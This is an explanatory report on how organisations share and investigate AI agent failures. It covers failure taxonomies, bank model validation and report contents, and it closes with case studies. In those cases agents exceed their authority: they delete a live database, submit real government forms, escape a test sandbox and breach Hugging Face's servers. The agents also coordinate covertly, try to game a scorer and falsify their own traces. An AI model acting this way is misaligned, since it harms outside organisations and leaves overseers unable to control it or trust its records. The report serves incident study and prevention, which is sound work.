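# Sharing AI agent failures between organisations through independent evaluators

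## What counts as an agent failure, and who checks agents from outside

Sharing an AI agent failure means passing information about it from the organisation where it happened to others that could suffer the same one. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Most widely used agents appeared, or gained their main abilities, in 2024 and 2025, and the channels for sharing their failures are still being developed. Outside investigators examine individual cases, and some evaluators work inside AI companies. Companies exchange reports in confidence, researchers maintain public databases, and a few laws require companies to report failures to a government.

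### Agents, incidents, near misses and traces

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the model plans a step, the software around it carries out that step with a tool and returns the result, and the model plans again. Asked for flights to Lisbon, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent may search an airline's site, check the traveller's calendar, pay for a ticket and email the itinerary to a colleague. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop the harness, and the software that gives the model its tools and memory the scaffold. A failure can start in the model, the harness or the scaffold.

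An incident is an event in which an agent causes harm or acts outside the authority that people gave it. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this deletion as realised harm. The previous month, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry lists that case as a demonstrated weakness because nobody documented harm to a customer. Of the registry's 487 records, 92 are safety failures that no attacker triggered.

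*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which counts an event only if it leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". Under this definition, an agent that opens a restricted folder and does nothing with the contents may not have caused an incident. The broader definition, which doesn't require harm, works better for warning other firms, because they would want to know that the agent got into the folder whatever it did next. It also clearly covers the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems (in OpenAI's case, at the model-hosting company Hugging Face).

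A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but didn't, either because someone or something stopped it or by chance. Suppose an office agent is told to tidy a shared drive and proposes deleting a folder of signed contracts. The software asks an employee for approval, and the employee refuses. If an agent exceeds its authority but causes no harm, a firm could reasonably classify the event as either a near miss or an incident.

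A trace records the prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and results of an agent's run. For the Lisbon trip, it would include the traveller's request, the model's written reasoning about fares, each page the agent opened, the payment and the airline's confirmation. If the agent booked the wrong month, the trace could show whether the request was ambiguous, the airline's page was misleading or the model misread a date. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this record matters more for agents than for other AI systems. An event involving an ordinary system may involve only one input and one output, but an agent incident unfolds across reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and changes in the agent's surroundings, and the harm may occur long after the step that went wrong.

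Not every user gets such a record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, using public information and letters to their makers. Ten gave users detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit.

### Why one firm's failure concerns others

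Agents that look like separate products often share most of their parts. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Firms also share safeguards. HubSpot, which sells business software, protects its agents with PurpleLlama, a set of safety tools that Meta makes openly available. A weakness in any of these components is therefore present at many firms. Reid and colleagues add that when a firm runs many copies of one agent, a flaw in one is in all of them, which does not happen in a workforce of people who think independently.

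Buying from a different supplier may do less to avoid shared errors than a firm would hope. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. The study leaves open whether the pattern holds in other domains, but it gives firms that use one developer's model a reason to care about failures in another's.

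A decent counterargument is that many failures are local. Kumar and colleagues describe agent failures as failures of whole systems, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. Many firms may rent the same model, but only one may have given it the password to a particular database. Pustozerova and colleagues list among the open research problems how to tell whether an incident generalises. A failure probably matters to other organisations when its cause lies in a shared component or a common habit. Firms that share no software can still have the same habit of giving agents more access than their tasks require.

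### Who can see what

No single party sees the whole of a failure. The developer, which trains the model, knows how it was trained and tested. The deployer, which puts the agent to work, knows what job the agent had, what it could access and what damage resulted. Sometimes one company fills both roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes the software around it and hosts the virtual computer it runs on, so OpenAI is well placed to follow a failure from start to finish, at least until the agent reaches another organisation's website.

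More often the knowledge is split between organisations. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses set up agents on top of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent, and that customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. If a Breeze agent emailed the wrong price to a thousand people, OpenAI, HubSpot and the business would each have part of the explanation.

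An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests, reviews or investigates AI systems, and it sees only what the developer or deployer agrees to show it. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents (Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex) and no information about any for 23. Evaluators also need to know about real failures to design their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that an attacker triggers the failure in every test. InjecAgent therefore doesn't cover failures like the Replit deletion, which no attacker triggered.

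Other parties learn of failures indirectly. An incident exchange collects confidential reports from member firms and returns lessons to them. It sees only what members submit, but it can compare cases that no single member could. An insurer learns of a failure when a policyholder makes a claim. It may hear of few because, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, standard policies leave significant gaps in cover for generative AI. Regulators see what the law requires firms to report and what their own inspectors find.

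### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long had models formally checked by people who did not build them. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. A "model" here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a forecast of loan losses. Validation means evaluating whether the model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are, generally before the bank first uses it. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change.

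The independence comes from what the regulators call "effective challenge". The people who criticise the model need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. They can be the bank's own staff. Under the 2026 text, the rigour of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

None of this formally applies to agents. The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on how banks use them. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) suggests that uses with graver consequences may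 warrant "more independent validation". The wording is deliberately soft. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm alert, explains that the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks.

Like a bank's model validators, AI evaluators provide expert criticism of something they did not build. Both may have to work without suppliers' proprietary information. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind a model it buys, and a firm that rents a language model is in the same position. The main difference is influence. Effective challenge requires enough influence to get the model changed, but an outside AI evaluator typically has only as much as the developer grants it. Agents are also harder to check, because a validator can compare a loss forecast with actual losses,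 while an agent chooses a long series of actions for which there may be no correct answer to compare. A bank's validators look for weaknesses common to several models within their own bank, whereas an evaluator that tests for several developers could notice the same weakness at different firms.

### Response, reporting and sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes three terms that are often used interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also run an information exchange among themselves. Its brief defines incident response as containing a failure, limiting the damage and recovering. Incident reporting is formally notifying a government authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It generally runs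 one way, from company to authority, and is generally required by law. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, depends on trust and does not require an incident.

An invented case shows the difference between responding to a failure, reporting it and sharing it. A retailer's customer-service agent reads an email containing a stranger's hidden instructions and sends that stranger other customers' order histories. Engineers immediately switch the agent off, revoke its access to the order system and work out whose records were leaked. If the leak meets a legal threshold, the retailer then reports to the authority what happened and how many people it affected. A second retailer with the same set-up learns about the weakness only when the first retailer, or the developer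 of the model, shares a general description of it and of the change that fixed it.

If a filter had blocked the outgoing message, there would have been nothing to recover from and quite possibly nothing to report, but the second retailer would have had just as much to learn. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses like this better than mandatory reporting does, and that broad reporting duties could discourage companies from passing on early warnings. Its members are among the companies that such duties would bind, so its argument for narrow duties deserves some caution, but the distinction between the three activities doesn't depend on that argument.

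### From one firm's failure to another firm's fix

Before the second retailer can benefit, someone must notice the failure, record it, investigate it and clear an account of it for release. Someone at the second retailer must then receive that account and act on it.

Agent failures are hard to notice because firms use agents so that nobody has to watch each step. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that follow an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either halt it or call a human. Monitoring is most needed when the stakes are high or the action is hard to undo, as with payments and deletions. But a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm its operators with alerts or miss important failures. Firms also need to keep the agent's trace long enough for someone to use it. EU law requires them to keep certain logs for at least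 six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period can end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

After establishing what happened, investigators try to explain why, and sometimes even the system's developers can't. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could say only that changes which had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

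Before a firm shares an account of a failure, somebody has to decide what it may contain. Traces can hold customers' data and trade secrets, which is why public databases usually lack an agent's reasoning text or browser history. Companies also share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a commercial advantage. The receiving organisation needs a named person to take in these accounts, because the Forum observes that warnings miss those who most need them when nobody has the job of receiving them. The recipient then has to check whether its own agent has the same component or the same excessive access, and change it if so. A deployer that rents its model can often narrow the agent's permissions or add an approval step itself, but if the fault lies in the model, it must wait for the developer to fix it.

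## What a failure report must contain to be useful to another firm

A failure report should help another firm judge whether its own agent could fail the same way, and a description of the harm is rarely enough for that. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025), in which the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents with similar injuries, one after it brakes unexpectedly on the road and the other after it misreads a stop sign. The two accidents would look alike in a database that records only the vehicle, the injury and a broad technical cause, although the fix for one would not prevent the other.

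A weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot let a crafted email extract private data. Microsoft fixed it, and public advisories describe what happened, but they omit the details that would explain why Copilot followed the commands hidden in the email. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish those commands from its user's requests, or may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Another firm with an email assistant would want to know which, because labelling outside text as untrusted might help in the first case but do little in the second.

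### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from a pilot's last mistake to how the company is run. Their version for agents sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are features of an agent's training and design that stay the same wherever it runs. They include the training data, human feedback, learning method, scaffold and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A fault in one of these can cause a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

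Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular job. Instructions may be vague, a tool may be out of service or more powerful than the task needs, and a web page may contain false or malicious text. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice whenever the order system limits its requests, a failure that another firm could never see despite running the same model.

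Cognitive errors are the closest to the incident. The agent may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. A coding assistant adding payments to a website could overlook existing code, or miss that subscribers need monthly billing. It could build its own card form when the payment company offers a safer one, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

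Most incidents have causes in more than one group. In a prompt injection, an agent treats malicious text as an instruction. The system factor may be a weak input filter, which the developer can improve, and the contextual factor may be a web page containing the text, which the deployer can block. The groups also overlap, so a badly specified training goal could count as a system factor or a contextual one. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever group best helps people find a remedy.

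### The records that reveal each cause

| Causes | Records that can reveal them | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| System | System prompt, scaffold logs, training details, logs of changes between versions | The developer, and whoever built the scaffold |
| Context | User's prompt, outside text the agent read, each tool's version, permissions and errors | The deployer, the user and the tool's provider |
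| Cognition | Reasoning text, responses and actions | Whoever stores the trace; sometimes only the developer has the full reasoning text |

The trace, which consists of the agent's reasoning text and the record of its actions, is the most valuable single record because it can provide evidence about all three groups. It is also the only direct evidence of a cognitive error. Investigators cannot tell from documentation about an agent whether it overlooked a warning or processed the warning and carried on. Because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, investigators may also need to rerun the task, which requires the same model version, settings and inputs.

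Ezell and colleagues recommend that a report give the exact version of the model and the system, identify each tool, what it allowed the agent to do and what access it required, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. They recommend that the firm keep the complete logs, the history of changes and the state of each tool before and after the failure, such as the contents of a shopping cart, for investigators who ask. The version number is probably the item most worth including, because a firm gives up almost nothing by disclosing it and readers can immediately check whether they run the same system.

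The records that explain the most are also the riskiest to release. A full trace of a successful attack may contain customers' data and trade secrets, and it could show a reader how to repeat the attack. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that a candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. As of 2025, organisations had no dedicated, secure infrastructure for exchanging such material (Ezell et al., 2025). Redaction can solve part of the problem, since a firm can remove customers' names from a log and leave the order of the tool calls intact.

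### The visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions during tests and in the company's internal use. In one category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved and gives less detail about each case than the company otherwise would, partly at those organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

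According to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026), a State Department official said that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. Hoefer writes that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that. All 20 applications were incomplete.

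Very little of this concerns the system. Curi and colleagues call the model a testing model. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, calls it "non-frontier" without giving a source for the description. Neither account gives the model's name, version or system prompt. Cross suggests that the cause was persistence, the same habit of working around obstacles that makes agents useful. That explanation is plausible and would point to training, but a firm would need details of the training to test it.

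The context is much clearer. The agent had lost its practice form, it could reach the live internet, and the real form was open to the public. The press accounts don't give the wording of the task. If the task included an instruction to stop when the practice form was missing, the agent disobeyed it. If the instructions didn't cover that situation, other firms should check their own instructions before they worry about the model. It would also help to know whether a person had to approve submissions.

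As for cognition, the agent may have mistaken the live site for part of the exercise, or it may have recognised the site as real and gone ahead. Its reasoning text might show which. Cross also reports that the practice page either failed to load "or was closed by the model". If the page failed to load, the chain of causes starts with a broken test, but if the model closed it, a more reliable page would not have prevented the failure.

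The accounts also omit the number of test runs. Twenty applications would mean that the agent usually turned to the real site if the practice page was missing in 25 runs, but rarely did so if it was missing in 100,000. Neither Curi and colleagues nor Cross explains the rise from one application in May to 19 in August, which could reflect a new model version or more testing.

Accounts of the remedy also differ. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations, while IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a restriction on only some types of internet access. A firm that wanted to copy the remedy would need to know which account is right.

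### A version another firm could use

Another firm doesn't need most of the missing material to protect itself. It needs enough to recognise its own set-up. A notice built only from the published facts could read as follows:

> During internal testing, a developer asked an AI agent to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy became unavailable, the agent used its live internet access to submit the real form on a public website, once in May 2026 and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, and the agency processed none of them. No attacker was involved. The developer discovered the submissions in late September and has since restricted internet access in its tests. Your agents may be exposed if you test them on imitations of real websites, they can reach the real sites during the test, and they can submit a form without a person's approval. To find similar incidents,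 you can search the logs of past tests for visits to the sites you imitate, beginning with runs in which the imitation failed. To prevent them, you can block the real addresses during tests and end a run when the imitation is unavailable.

The advice in the last paragraph is inferred from the facts and is not Anthropic's own recommendation. The notice contains no prompt, reasoning text or scaffold code, and it does not name the agency. It would still help a firm that has never used Claude, because the weakness lies at least partly in the design of the test. Anthropic could improve the notice considerably, while revealing little, by adding the model's version, the reason the practice page was unavailable, whether the instructions covered that situation, and the number of runs.

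### How long to keep the evidence

Nobody can write such a notice if the logs no longer exist, and failures can go unnoticed for months. The May application was discovered more than four months after the agent submitted it. Another Anthropic case dated from January, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this case and three others in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the other three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July.

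A firm needs a reliable index of what each run had access to, as well as the logs themselves. Anthropic had the January transcript all along but discovered it late because its first scan missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

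Customers' records may not last as long as Anthropic's test transcripts did. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under the 30-day default, a record from January would have been gone by August. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store none of their data by default, which can leave investigators with nothing to examine.

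Ezell and colleagues recommend that firms keep logs for a default period and extend it when a case needs investigation. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or makes purchases through a user's account. Only the second measure helps with failures discovered after the default period ends, but it leaves users with somewhat less privacy. A firm could limit this loss by deleting the contents of conversations early and keeping only a record of versions, times and tool calls.

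The record must also be trustworthy. An agent with enough access could falsify its own trace, so tamper-resistant logs are a sensible precaution. Hoefer reports that voluntary US guidance, published in October 2026, calls for them.

### Linking an action to a particular agent

An organisation affected by an agent's action may not know that an agent was responsible. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police through their website. According to IANS, the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank. To the police, it looked like any other anonymous message. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October where the tip had come from.

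Linking a submission on a website to the agent run that produced it requires data from both the website and the agent. The website's log may show when a message arrived and from which network address. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing each agent log with the time, the location, anonymised codes for the user and the session, and an identifier for the model or component that acted. An investigator can then match the submission to one tool call in one run and identify the exact version involved. OpenAI's feedback process uses a simpler method. A user who reports a problem can include a conversation code, which staff use to find the right log.

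Each component needs its own log because one agent may contain several models. If one model proposes actions and another checks them, a combined record may not show whether the checker approved a bad action or never received it. It is even harder to tell who did what when an agent works in a person's own browser, because snapshots of the screen may not show whether the person or the agent accepted a website's terms in an earlier session. A report can omit the session code, which other firms don't need, as long as the reporting firm keeps it for investigators.

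### Safety incidents and security incidents

How much of a report should circulate, and how soon, depends partly on whether an attacker was involved. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the OECD's views, treats security as a branch of safety that also has to deal with malicious people. In one safety incident, a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, so officials fined an unrelated person. In a case the commentary classes as a security incident, someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make a trading agent hand over 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether.

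The OECD's common reporting framework doesn't cover three things security specialists need to know: how easily someone could repeat the attack, how many attackers already know the method, and whether other products share the vulnerable component. The answers determine whom to warn. Publicity helps defenders when many attackers already know of a weakness, but when few do, the commentary favours secrecy until the affected systems have a fix. It proposes either adding security fields to the framework or flagging these cases for a separate process.

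The US guidance of October 2026 makes a similar distinction. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions it was not instructed to take and compromises its operator's controls by doing so, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The definition excludes cases where an agent mainly follows an attacker's hidden instructions. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident because nobody had hacked the model.

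But a report can be unsafe to publish in full even when no attacker was involved. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Even if no outsider prompted it, a detailed account could lead attackers to the flaw. The commentary allows for this by calling for a clear route from the safety process to the security process whenever an incident may reveal a vulnerability. Other firms could learn at once that an agent had exploited a flaw it came across, and get the technical details after the server's owner had repaired it. The visa case needs no such delay, because the form was open to anyone.

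## Independent investigations after an incident

In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI investigated the incident itself and also let outside investigators examine the evidence. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day, so readers can compare them and see what the outsiders added.

### The Hugging Face incident

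OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. It had turned off several of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

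According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, agents got around the isolation on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They also used that service to leave messages for one another. They found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

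Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent but didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Each company had part of the explanation, and they made the connection on the day they compared evidence. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

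The details came out slowly. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing for more details, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. At the end of July, Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' openness in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI had just added seven short points to its statement, while Hugging Face had published a detailed post-mortem. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been exchanging messages since May. The full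 reports followed on 26 August.

The attack might never have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had communicated warnings better internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders followed a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages and probing the network, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and testing resumed on 7 July, but the leaders handling the response did not understand the significance of the messages.

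On 6 July, OpenAI warned JFrog, which makes the package software, about one of the flaws. The people in charge at OpenAI did not yet understand the larger problem, but JFrog could now fix the flaw for its other customers.

### How the outsiders investigated

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, joined them as a contractor. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

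The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later.

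At first the investigators had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and part of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million message board entries, which contained more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. They still could not tell how much of the agents' activity was missing, so they ran a test on their second visit. They drew 100 messages at random, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them, but found the agent responsible for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

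For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. That brought the total to about 1,300, all with the agents' full reasoning text. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

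Other investigators should copy this test. An outsider who receives a company's records usually has to trust that they are complete, but here a sample of 100 messages was enough to show that most of the relevant evidence was missing. The test requires a second set of records to check against, which in this case was the message board.

### What they found

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period covered, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. They often acknowledged in their reasoning text that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

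The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But having read the ExploitGym paper, they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. METR examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and classed about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model did the classifying, and the investigators didn't have time to check it carefully.

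In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents also falsified their own traces, making the record differ from what had happened. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the method, but METR thinks the true share is somewhat higher and can't rule out having missed subtler cases. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people. This is only mildly reassuring, because a trace altered to fool a scorer will mislead a human investigator just as well.

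METR also found that a single agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents with little of their budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. METR searched every transcript for agents that thought of alerting a person to what was going on and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some saw no easy way to report anything, and others treated the message board as the authority to report to. In one case, an agent found a private key in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the leak.

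### The limits that METR states

The investigators could not read the evidence themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless. METR noticed no outright lies from Sol but is not confident that it would have caught them.

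The investigators also couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had withdrawn access to it after the incident and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Some agents had communicated through channels other than the main board. The transcripts recorded only when a run began and ended, so the investigators had to estimate the time of each action. METR calls its answers preliminary, which seems right for the more detailed claims about motive. The main counts are more reliable because the message board and the transcripts support each other.

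### Two reports on one day

OpenAI's report is shorter than METR and Redwood's, at 37 pages to 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but its scope is much broader. It runs from the first messages in May to the clean-up in late July and discusses causes and remedies, while METR and Redwood cover one week of the agents' behaviour in detail. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

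The falsified traces are the most important finding that only the outside investigators reported. OpenAI wrote that agents had tried to tamper with their records, but that no attempt it observed had affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts METR received. Any firm deciding how far to trust its own traces would want to know whether they do and, if so, what protected that log.

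The outside investigators also supplied the numbers of agents and messages, searched for agents that had considered alerting a person, and estimated how complete their evidence was. OpenAI's report doesn't give the prompt, a gap that Forlini pointed out. METR doesn't reproduce it either, but reports that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Other firms can therefore conclude that a clear instruction was not enough. Readers can't tell whether the same is true of Claude's visa applications, because the published accounts leave out the wording of the task.

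The published record doesn't show who first worked out the agents' motive. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, correcting the common account that they went there to steal answers. OpenAI's summary of 26 August also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, although the company's technical report still presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. OpenAI had been reading the investigators' drafts since early August and says their work informed its own analysis.

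Some of the most useful findings for other developers appear only in OpenAI's account. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Other developers could respond by removing broken tasks, rewarding agents that stop when a task is impossible, and monitoring internal tests as closely as public products. But METR and Redwood had no mandate to check these findings, and the estimate about monitoring deserves particular caution because OpenAI already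 knew about the incident when it tuned its monitors.

### The argument over scope

Critics objected that OpenAI had set the investigation's scope. The period covered excluded the earlier incidents in training and the days up to 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The seven questions did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. Some critics refused to call the result independent because OpenAI could remove material from the report and decline to invite the same investigators next time.

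METR partly concedes the last point, writing that it knew its work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement of what was important, but that is much better than not knowing whether anything is missing.

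Defenders of the arrangement reply that OpenAI twice extended the investigators' access beyond the two days originally planned. On 3 August METR proposed a much broader set of data, and OpenAI initially preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. Eleven days later OpenAI agreed to provide most of what METR wanted under a revised request. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying their traces, which they would have missed if the investigation had ended on schedule.

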